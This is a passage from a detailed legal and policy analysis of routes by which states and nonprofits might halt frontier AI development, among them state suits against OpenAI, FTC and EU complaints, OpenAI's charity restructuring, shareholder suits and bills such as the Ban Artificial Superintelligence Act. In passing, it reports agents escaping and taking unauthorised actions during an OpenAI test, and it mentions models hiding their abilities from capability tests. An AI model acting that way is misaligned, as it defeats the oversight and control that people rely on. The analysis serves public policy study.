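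Uthmeier also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano wrote that there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that he does not think OpenAI is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Unlike the chief executives' older remarks, this warning comes from a current director and concerns his own company and the near future.

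Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has already agreed with him. Five days before he filed the motion, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that they can control them. Uthmeier writes that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", and invites them to consent to the order. But Altman was calling for restraint across the industry, and this order would bind only OpenAI. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* quotes a similar point in the reply from company spokesperson Drew Pusateri. He said that OpenAI would work with Florida on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", and pointed to its decision to pause training.

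OpenAI can make the more technical objection that Florida is requesting more before trial than it asked for in its June complaint. A temporary injunction normally protects what the claimant could win at trial, and the complaint is about ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida can answer that it pleaded public nuisance and asked the court to end the threat of future harm, or it can seek to amend the complaint. The judge could avoid the problem by refusing the first order and granting some of the other five.

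Uthmeier argues that the state needs to show only that it is likely to win, an easier test than a private claimant faces. It is also unclear whether a judge in Highlands County can control what OpenAI trains in California. News coverage up to 26 November 2026 reports no ruling on the motion.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, describes the suits as the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits share counsel and contain large identical passages. Many of the claims resemble those that states had recently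 settled with Meta.

The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. They allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and an end to misleading claims about safety, and some also want OpenAI to delete data it collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Pusateri replied that no system is perfect, that OpenAI had introduced protections for different ages, and that it would keep improving them.

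The states also want the courts to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models until the company can ensure that such systems will be aligned with human values. People who worry about AI catastrophe have long feared self-improvement because a model that can do AI research could help build a stronger successor, which could build a stronger one still, faster than people could check the results.

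This request covers less than Florida's, which applies to every new model, but its condition could be harder to meet. OpenAI could meet Florida's condition by finding an acceptable outsider to approve its models. There is no generally accepted way to ensure that a highly capable model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about what those values are. OpenAI might have to stop this work indefinitely if a judge took "ensure" literally, but nothing would change if the judge accepted the company's own assurance. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* says OpenAI must "show" that it has met the condition. That wording is more workable because a judge can ask to see the evidence.

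The states have also attached the request to cases that are mostly about other issues. A judge could find that OpenAI lied to parents without learning anything about self-improving models. The cybersecurity incidents the states cite are more relevant, but the states could easily drop this request in a settlement and keep the protections for children. A nonprofit that cares mainly about catastrophic risk should therefore try to persuade an attorney general early that the request matters, and offer evidence for it specifically.

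Texas, California and Oregon have also sued OpenAI, so it now faces at least twelve states in many courts at once. Oregon wants $2 billion, according to Konnath's *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (2026). The nonprofits that sued in California have only one case, but a defeat for one state would not normally prevent another from winning under its own law, so a request that fails in Kansas might succeed in Iowa.

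No nonprofit's complaint is known to have prompted Florida's suit or the eight that followed. Florida's criminal inquiry began with the chat logs. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, explained the October suits by saying the states would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation.

Private law firms may have had more influence. Florida's complaint lists three lawyers from one firm, Keller Postman, alongside the state's own. States often pay outside firms a share of the money they recover, which gives those firms a financial reason to seek penalties and damages but much less reason to spend time on an order about future models. It is not clear how Florida pays its outside lawyers, but a nonprofit could offer free help with seeking such an order, work that might otherwise be neglected.

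### How a complaint works

Anyone can complain to an attorney general or the FTC. The complainant does not need standing, because it is asking an official to act and not asking a judge for an order. The FTC has an online form for ordinary consumers, which adds their reports to a database that law enforcers can search. A nonprofit that wants a halt would send a formal request for an investigation, with the facts, the law it thinks the company broke and the order it wants. The request would then go through roughly these stages:

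1. The FTC's staff read it and decide whether to look further.
2. If they do, the FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas.
3. The staff recommend closing the matter, settling it or bringing a case.
4. The commissioners vote on whether to bring a case, either before the agency's own judge or in a federal court.
5. If they want an immediate injunction, they have to persuade a federal judge.

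The matter can end at any of these stages. The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so a nonprofit may never learn whether anyone used its evidence.

The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. This helps a nonprofit because the FTC can act on likely injury without waiting for it to happen. Deception is easier to prove, since the FTC can compare what a company told its customers with what the company's staff knew.

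The FTC has sometimes made companies destroy AI models. In 2021, it accused the photo-storage company Everalbum of misleading customers about facial recognition, and the settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built with their photos. A similar order against a frontier developer would be drastic, but it would penalize the misuse of data, so the company could still train another model on data it had obtained lawfully.

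Neither the FTC nor an attorney general usually has a duty to act on a complaint. The leading federal case is *Heckler v. Chaney*, from 1985. Death-row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had not approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law unless Congress has given it specific instructions about when to enforce. State courts are also reluctant to order an attorney general to sue.

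If one official does nothing, the nonprofit can try another. California's Unfair Competition Law also lets district attorneys and some city attorneys sue, including the city attorney of San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Officials in other states may also be willing to act when the federal government is not. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes how Florida's Republican leaders have gone against President Trump on AI.

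### What became of earlier complaints

In March 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research nonprofit in Washington, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. It argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. It relied partly on OpenAI's account of the model's dangers, including disinformation and help with weapons. It also wanted independent experts to assess future models before OpenAI could release them. Florida sought a similar requirement three years later.

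The FTC's 20-page demand for records from OpenAI became public in July 2023. The nonprofit could reasonably claim some success, although the FTC did not say what had prompted the investigation. The agency asked mainly about data security and false statements that ChatGPT made about real people. OpenAI continued to release models, and the FTC had not brought a case by the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

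The agency's priorities can also change with the president. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations from the previous administration, in case they burdened AI innovation too heavily. That December, the FTC set aside an order it had imposed a year earlier on Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. If a nonprofit persuades the FTC to open an investigation under one administration, the next administration may close it.

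In February 2026, another nonprofit, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 when it released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. A company can therefore break the law by breaking its own safety promises, even if it was free not to make them.

OpenAI had classified the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, as a precaution. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not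 confirm or deny that it was investigating.

This shows what a small nonprofit can do with public documents. It compared OpenAI's written promise with the company's account of a new model and identified a statute that made the discrepancy legally significant. But the most the attorney general could win under SB 53 is a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI. The company can also avoid the problem in future by rewriting its framework. Bonta's suit nine months later centred on the Hugging Face attack, according to the Associated Press.

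SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for members of the public, including nonprofits, to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The office does not have to stop the developer after a report, but a record of repeated incidents could help an attorney general later.

The FTC's investigation of the whole industry, which became public in September 2026, could lead to more than either complaint did because it includes Anthropic as well as OpenAI. No public evidence suggests that a nonprofit prompted it. Nonprofits can send the FTC evidence while it investigates, which is probably easier than persuading it to open an investigation. But the investigation does not stop the companies from training, and the FTC would have to persuade a judge to order a halt.

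### Complaints in Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission explicit power over frontier models. The Commission supervises companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If necessary, it can require a company to restrict access to a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

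A nonprofit has limited formal rights to invoke these powers. Anyone can complain about a breach of the Act to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. But only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the Act gives a specific right to complain about those models only to "downstream providers", which build a model into their own AI systems. A nonprofit that offers a chatbot built on a company's model might qualify, even if the chatbot is free.

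Other nonprofits can write to the Commission informally or take their evidence to its scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can use an alert as a reason to start testing the model, but is not obliged to restrict it.

The AI Act is much less useful for stopping development. It generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Models can cause harm during testing, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. The Commission could keep a dangerous model away from European customers, which would reduce the reward for building it, but a company could still train the model in California and use it internally.

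European data protection law gives complainants stronger rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone whose personal data a company handles can complain to a national data protection authority, or ask a nonprofit to do it for them. Some countries also allow a nonprofit to complain without being asked. In 2025, the Austrian nonprofit noyb filed a GDPR complaint against OpenAI in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his own children.

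The authority has to handle the complaint and report on its progress or outcome within three months. If it does not, the person can take the authority to court, and can also challenge a decision to reject the complaint. An American who complains to the FTC has no comparable right. The right does not guarantee a penalty, though. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a German bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. It held that an authority does not have to impose a corrective measure for every breach if the company has already dealt with the problem.

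### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, showed how quickly a regulator can suspend an AI service. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, had not told people about the collection, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also sometimes gave false information about people, and a recent fault had exposed some users' conversations and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response.

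The Garante acted on its own initiative and did not need a judge's permission. In April, it listed the conditions OpenAI had to meet to get the order lifted. OpenAI gave people more information, let them object to the use of their data for training, and asked users to confirm their age. It restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the order.

The Garante's order is the closest a regulator has come to imposing what the nonprofits want on a frontier developer, but it did not halt development. It stopped a service in one country, where people could get round the block with software that disguised their location, and OpenAI kept training models elsewhere. The conditions for lifting the order were about privacy, so OpenAI could meet them without limiting its models' capabilities or making them easier to control.

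In January 2025, the Garante took similar action against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, within days of a complaint from Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. A nonprofit that wants a quick suspension in Europe would probably have the best chance against a company that refuses to cooperate with the regulator.

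The Garante would now find it harder to act alone against OpenAI. In March 2023, the company had no office in the EU that could serve as its main establishment, so each national authority could deal with it directly. OpenAI has since set up in Ireland, so the Irish authority now leads on complaints about its data handling across the EU. Other national authorities can still impose urgent measures on their own territory, but for no more than three months.

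## Using charity and company law against a developer's own structure

Attorneys general also supervise charities, and OpenAI began as one in 2015, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into its charter.

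Some critics think these promises provide the best legal grounds for challenging a developer. In a nuisance case, a judge has to decide how much risk from AI is unreasonable, with little precedent, but a judge enforcing a charity's purpose starts from a standard that the developer wrote and used to attract donors and staff. OpenAI promised in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first.

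This approach cannot reach every frontier developer, because Google, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary companies. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was a benefit corporation under Nevada law but had dropped that status by May 2024.

### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no owners to object if its directors misuse its money, so policing this falls mainly to the state attorney general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also has authority over OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, because its headquarters and charitable assets are in California.

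California also lets a few other people, including directors, sue when someone misuses a charity's assets. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who has already sued can continue after losing her seat on the board. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 might have used this rule if a court had applied California law. Instead, OpenAI reinstated Altman within days, and most of those directors left the board.

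A donor may be able to sue if the gift came with conditions. In 2005 a California appeal court allowed a foundation that had given $1 million for an endowed chair at UCLA to sue over whether the chairholder met the agreed conditions. Someone who gives money without conditions usually cannot sue.

A nonprofit with no connection to the charity can ask to become a relator, a private party that sues with the attorney general's permission. The attorney general can refuse. If the attorney general agrees, the nonprofit would normally have to pay for the case, and the attorney general could still take control of it or end it.

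Without that permission, an outside nonprofit usually cannot sue, because courts fear that charities would spend their money fighting lawsuits from anyone who disagreed with them. Some courts make an exception for beneficiaries with a special interest, usually members of a small and definite group. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), for example, a court in Washington, D.C. allowed elderly women to sue over plans to close a free home for poor widows, because they were eligible to live there. OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone on earth, so it is hard for anyone to claim a special interest.

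### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

Since they could not sue, the nonprofits wrote letters. Public Citizen (2024) sent its first on 9 January, asking Attorney General Bonta to investigate whether he should dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit. The nonprofit was supposed to control the for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019. Public Citizen's main evidence was that when the nonprofit's board fired Altman, investors and employees with shares to sell forced it to reverse the decision. The letter cited a California statute that lets the attorney general seek to dissolve a charity that fails to carry out its purposes. It also cited Blue Cross of California, which had to give more than $3.2 billion to health foundations after it moved its assets to a for-profit company.

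Dissolution would not have halted AI development. Public Citizen wanted the value of OpenAI's assets to go to new foundations for AI ethics and safety, and the business could have carried on under its investors.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to separate its nonprofit from its business. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science. That month Encode filed a friend-of-the-court brief in Elon Musk's suit, supporting his request for a preliminary injunction against the change. It argued that the public would lose a developer with a legal duty to put safety first. The judge refused the injunction in March 2025 but offered an early trial.

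Pressure on the attorneys general grew that spring. More than 50 Californian labour and nonprofit groups petitioned Bonta in April, accusing OpenAI of letting private parties profit from charitable assets, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Ten former employees, backed by three Nobel Prize winners, wrote to Bonta and to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. One of the ten, Page Hedley, told The Associated Press in *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* that he worried about who would own and control the technology. Meta, a competitor, had also urged Bonta to stop the conversion, The Markup (2025) reported.

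On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to separate the nonprofit from the business and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It is unclear how much the letters contributed. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 in response to news of the conversion, and her office credits the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, who, unlike the letter-writers, could sue to stop the deal.

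The two attorneys general also used that power to raise safety. On 5 September 2025, after news reports linked ChatGPT to several deaths, they wrote to OpenAI's board that safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025) note in *Too Much Chatter?* that they also reminded the board that the restructuring was subject to their review. They could treat safety as part of what OpenAI owed the public as a charity, whereas the states that later sued over ChatGPT had to rely on consumer and nuisance law.

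A week later, Public Citizen asked the two attorneys general to reject the new plan too, in its sixth letter on the subject, *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. They approved it in October, with conditions.

### The October 2025 terms

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these main terms on safety and control, and Delaware obtained similar ones:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new PBC, and it can remove them.
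- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
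- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission.

The power to halt covers the "release" of models. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops them, so it could perhaps use its approval right to stop a training run, but the memorandum does not say so. The contract that defines the right is not public.

The ex-employees' letter grew into a campaign called Not For Private Gain, which includes lawyers from Encode and LASST. The campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, which would have left the nonprofit with no more power than a minority shareholder. But it also says that the mission, which used to come before profit in every decision, now does so only on safety and security, and that the nonprofit gave up its right to govern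 AGI and its claim to profits above a cap.

OpenAI's nonprofit instead received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It will get more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to prefer faster development. Other shareholders can also remove directors of the public benefit corporation by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

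The promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it survived only in a weak form. The company must publish the Charter and treat it as a description of its principles. *Not For Private Gain* says the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and the certificate does not include it.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was less impressed than the former employees, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

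Later, in May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had resisted. By his account, the committee has done more than Weissman's remark would suggest, but he did not explain when or why it acted, and delaying a release is much less than halting development.

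The Hugging Face attack was a harder test. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a test on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The campaigners could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. Kolter was still the only director who sat solely on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had until late October to add another.

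If OpenAI breaks the terms of its memorandum with Attorney General Bonta, he can take the company to San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits that campaigned for the terms cannot sue to enforce them, because only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties, but they can send him evidence, as they did before. OpenAI has subpoenaed several of its critics, including Encode.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk could sue OpenAI himself because he had donated $38 million to it in its early years. He accused the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of stealing a charity by building a business on it. He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping through its investments. He filed the case in federal court in August 2024, after dropping an earlier one in state court.

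According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), Musk wanted the judge to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. These remedies would have caused enormous disruption but would not have barred OpenAI from training a new model. OpenAI's lawyers centred their defence on Musk's ownership of a competitor.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims.

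Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed the suit in August 2024, so his main claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. He said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he was aware of it as early as 2021, two years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

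So no one has decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI broke one by turning towards profit. OpenAI argued that his gifts came with no promise that it would stay a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

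Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but it is unclear whether he has. The headline of International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) refers to an appeal in a separate case, about xAI's trade secrets.

Other donors face the same problem as Musk. A charity can drift from its purpose for years, and by the time the change is obvious it may be too late to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, so Bonta could still act on some events that were too old for Musk to sue over. He has agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI left no important facts out of what it told him.

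### What shareholders can do

A nonprofit that is neither a donor nor a director can buy shares in a developer once it lists on a stock exchange. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, a week after the four nonprofits sued it. It sold its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI was still private in September, when Not For Private Gain wrote that the company was reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner.

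The table shows the stake a nonprofit would need in Anthropic, a Delaware corporation, with the number of shares calculated at the opening price.

| Action | Minimum holding | The most it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting records | One share | Board minutes and related papers |
| Making a proposal | $25,000 for one year (225 shares), $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three | A vote that normally does not bind the directors |
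| Suing over the public benefit purpose | $2 million on the day of filing (17,938 shares) | An order against a decision that ignored the purpose |

Inspecting company records is the cheapest of these options. A shareholder in a Delaware company can demand records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing, if there is a credible basis to suspect it. In 2020 the Delaware courts let pension funds inspect records of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, to find out how its board had dealt with the opioid crisis. A nonprofit shareholder could similarly request records showing what Anthropic's directors knew about their AI's unauthorised actions. Delaware narrowed the right in 2025, mostly to formal papers such as minutes and board presentations, so the nonprofit probably would not see engineers' messages.

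Shareholder proposals are better for publicity than for stopping AI development. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked shareholders of Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, to vote for reports on AI-generated misinformation. Both proposals failed. Founders control most of the votes at both companies, as they do at Anthropic, where the seven co-founders together hold 50.1%. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The table shows the federal holding periods adopted in 2020, but in October 2025 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission suggested that companies might be able to exclude non-binding proposals altogether.

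A suit to enforce the company's public benefit purpose comes closest to what a nonprofit wants. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law restricts these suits to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in shares. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so 2% would have cost about $22 billion. Once Anthropic listed, the threshold fell to $2 million, which several nonprofits could raise together, although a charity's directors would have to justify putting so much into one stock.

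Winning would be much harder than buying the shares. Directors satisfy the duty to balance if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of sound judgment could approve it. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, so its directors could easily explain why a halt would hurt shareholders. No Delaware judge appears to have used the duty to stop a company's main business.

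On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will remain under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise goes further than the duty to balance, but a shareholder cannot enforce it like a term of the charter.

Someone who sues on a company's behalf must also generally have owned shares at the time of the directors' alleged misconduct. A nonprofit that bought shares at Anthropic's listing could therefore challenge the company's next training run, but probably not its handling of incidents earlier in 2026.

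OpenAI's charter gives a shareholder a stronger basis for a suit, because it bars directors from considering profit on questions of safety. A shareholder suing over that rule could argue that section 367 does not apply, since it covers only suits over how directors balance competing interests. No court has ruled on this. If the section does apply, a claimant would need to own 2% of OpenAI until the company lists, a stake worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation CBS News reported in May.

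## Campaigning for a law that stops development

Unlike a lawsuit, a statute can cover every developer in a country, and a treaty can cover many countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, began with technical work on AI safety but has shifted its focus towards policy and public communication since 2023.

MIRI's governance researchers think a halt has to be worldwide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a worldwide halt with light regulation of private companies, an American government project to build advanced AI first, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low only under a coordinated halt. They accept that a halt would be difficult to set up and would delay AI's benefits. They want governments to start by building an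 "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop AI development on demand. Someone who opposes a halt today could still support building the off switch in case the evidence changes.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the terms of a treaty led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI that is much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The limits are based on the number of operations, or basic arithmetic steps, that a computer performs to train a model:

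- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments restrict research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.

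People could keep using existing models, but the limit on training is below what some of those models required. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The halt could last for decades.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. This is a serious objection to a purely American statute or lawsuit. But a rival that can reach today's frontier in six months might take much longer to go beyond it, especially if it has been learning from American models. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long anyone would need to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

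MIRI's researchers also admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, so they suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures that help governments trust each other. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered a draft treaty.

### What the law would have to define

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to release advanced models. The department could also order a company to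 disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

Any law like this has to define what it forbids. The amount of computation used in training is the easiest thing to define, because a developer can calculate it before training begins and an inspector can check it from the number of chips and how long they run. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause in the Sanders bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That is probably less than OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023, so the bill would stop companies from training new models well below the current frontier.

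However, developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 10^24 in just over two years, and its developer could train it legally under the Sanders bill. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which a limit on training does not restrict.

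The law could let a regulator lower the limit. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require federal testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of which models are covered, but Congress would have to approve it, according to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills. Waiting for Congress each time could be too slow. MIRI's researchers would instead restrict research that makes training more efficient. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think that otherwise even ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous.

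A law could instead forbid particular capabilities, which are closer to what people fear, but they are hard to define precisely, as the sponsors of the Sanders bill found. An early summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that existing chatbots already do that. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they described AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. That is narrower, but it is still unclear whether a model has to beat an average person or the best expert, and who decides what counts as a domain.

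A ban on capabilities also has the same timing problem as the order the four nonprofits want, because a developer might break the ban by accident and find out only after the dangerous model exists. The regulator could require periodic tests during training and stop the run if the model comes too close to the limit, but the tests would have to catch a model that hides its abilities.

Finally, a law could define the AI it bans by the outcome it is meant to prevent. The Sanders bill also bans AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This covers a dangerous model whatever its size or training method. But a prosecutor would have to prove that a model could do something no model has ever done, and the experts would disagree, much as they would in a nuisance case. Judges are also reluctant to send people to prison under a vague law, and the bill's maximum sentence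 is 20 years.

The best option is probably a law that requires permission for training runs above a set amount of computation and uses capability tests to determine whether a run may continue. The limit would cover some harmless models, but developers would know when they need to ask for permission.

Sanders had proposed a simpler measure in March, a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to stop companies from building new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. An inspector can see a building site much more easily than a training run, but companies could continue to train models in their existing data centres.

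### What the states have passed

The laws that states have passed are much weaker than these proposals. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on a new model's risks when they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, which is useful because the Hugging Face attack came from a test inside OpenAI.

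No official can order a training run to stop merely because it is dangerous. If a company's framework promises to pause training, the attorney general, who alone enforces the penalties, could try to hold the company to that promise, but only until the company published a weaker framework.

Nonprofits helped write SB 53. Encode was one of its official sponsors, which in California are outside groups that propose a bill and campaign for it. The year before, Encode supported SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

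New York's RAISE Act also lost its strongest provision. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't let the office or the attorney general stop a training run. The ban that Hochul removed would not have stopped one either, because it covered only deployment.

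Illinois's SB 315 seems to follow the same pattern of publication and reporting duties enforced by the state's attorney general, and to add independent audits. An audit would give the state better evidence than a company's own account of its safety. But the law does not appear to let the auditors or the attorney general stop training.

### Letting nonprofits enforce the law

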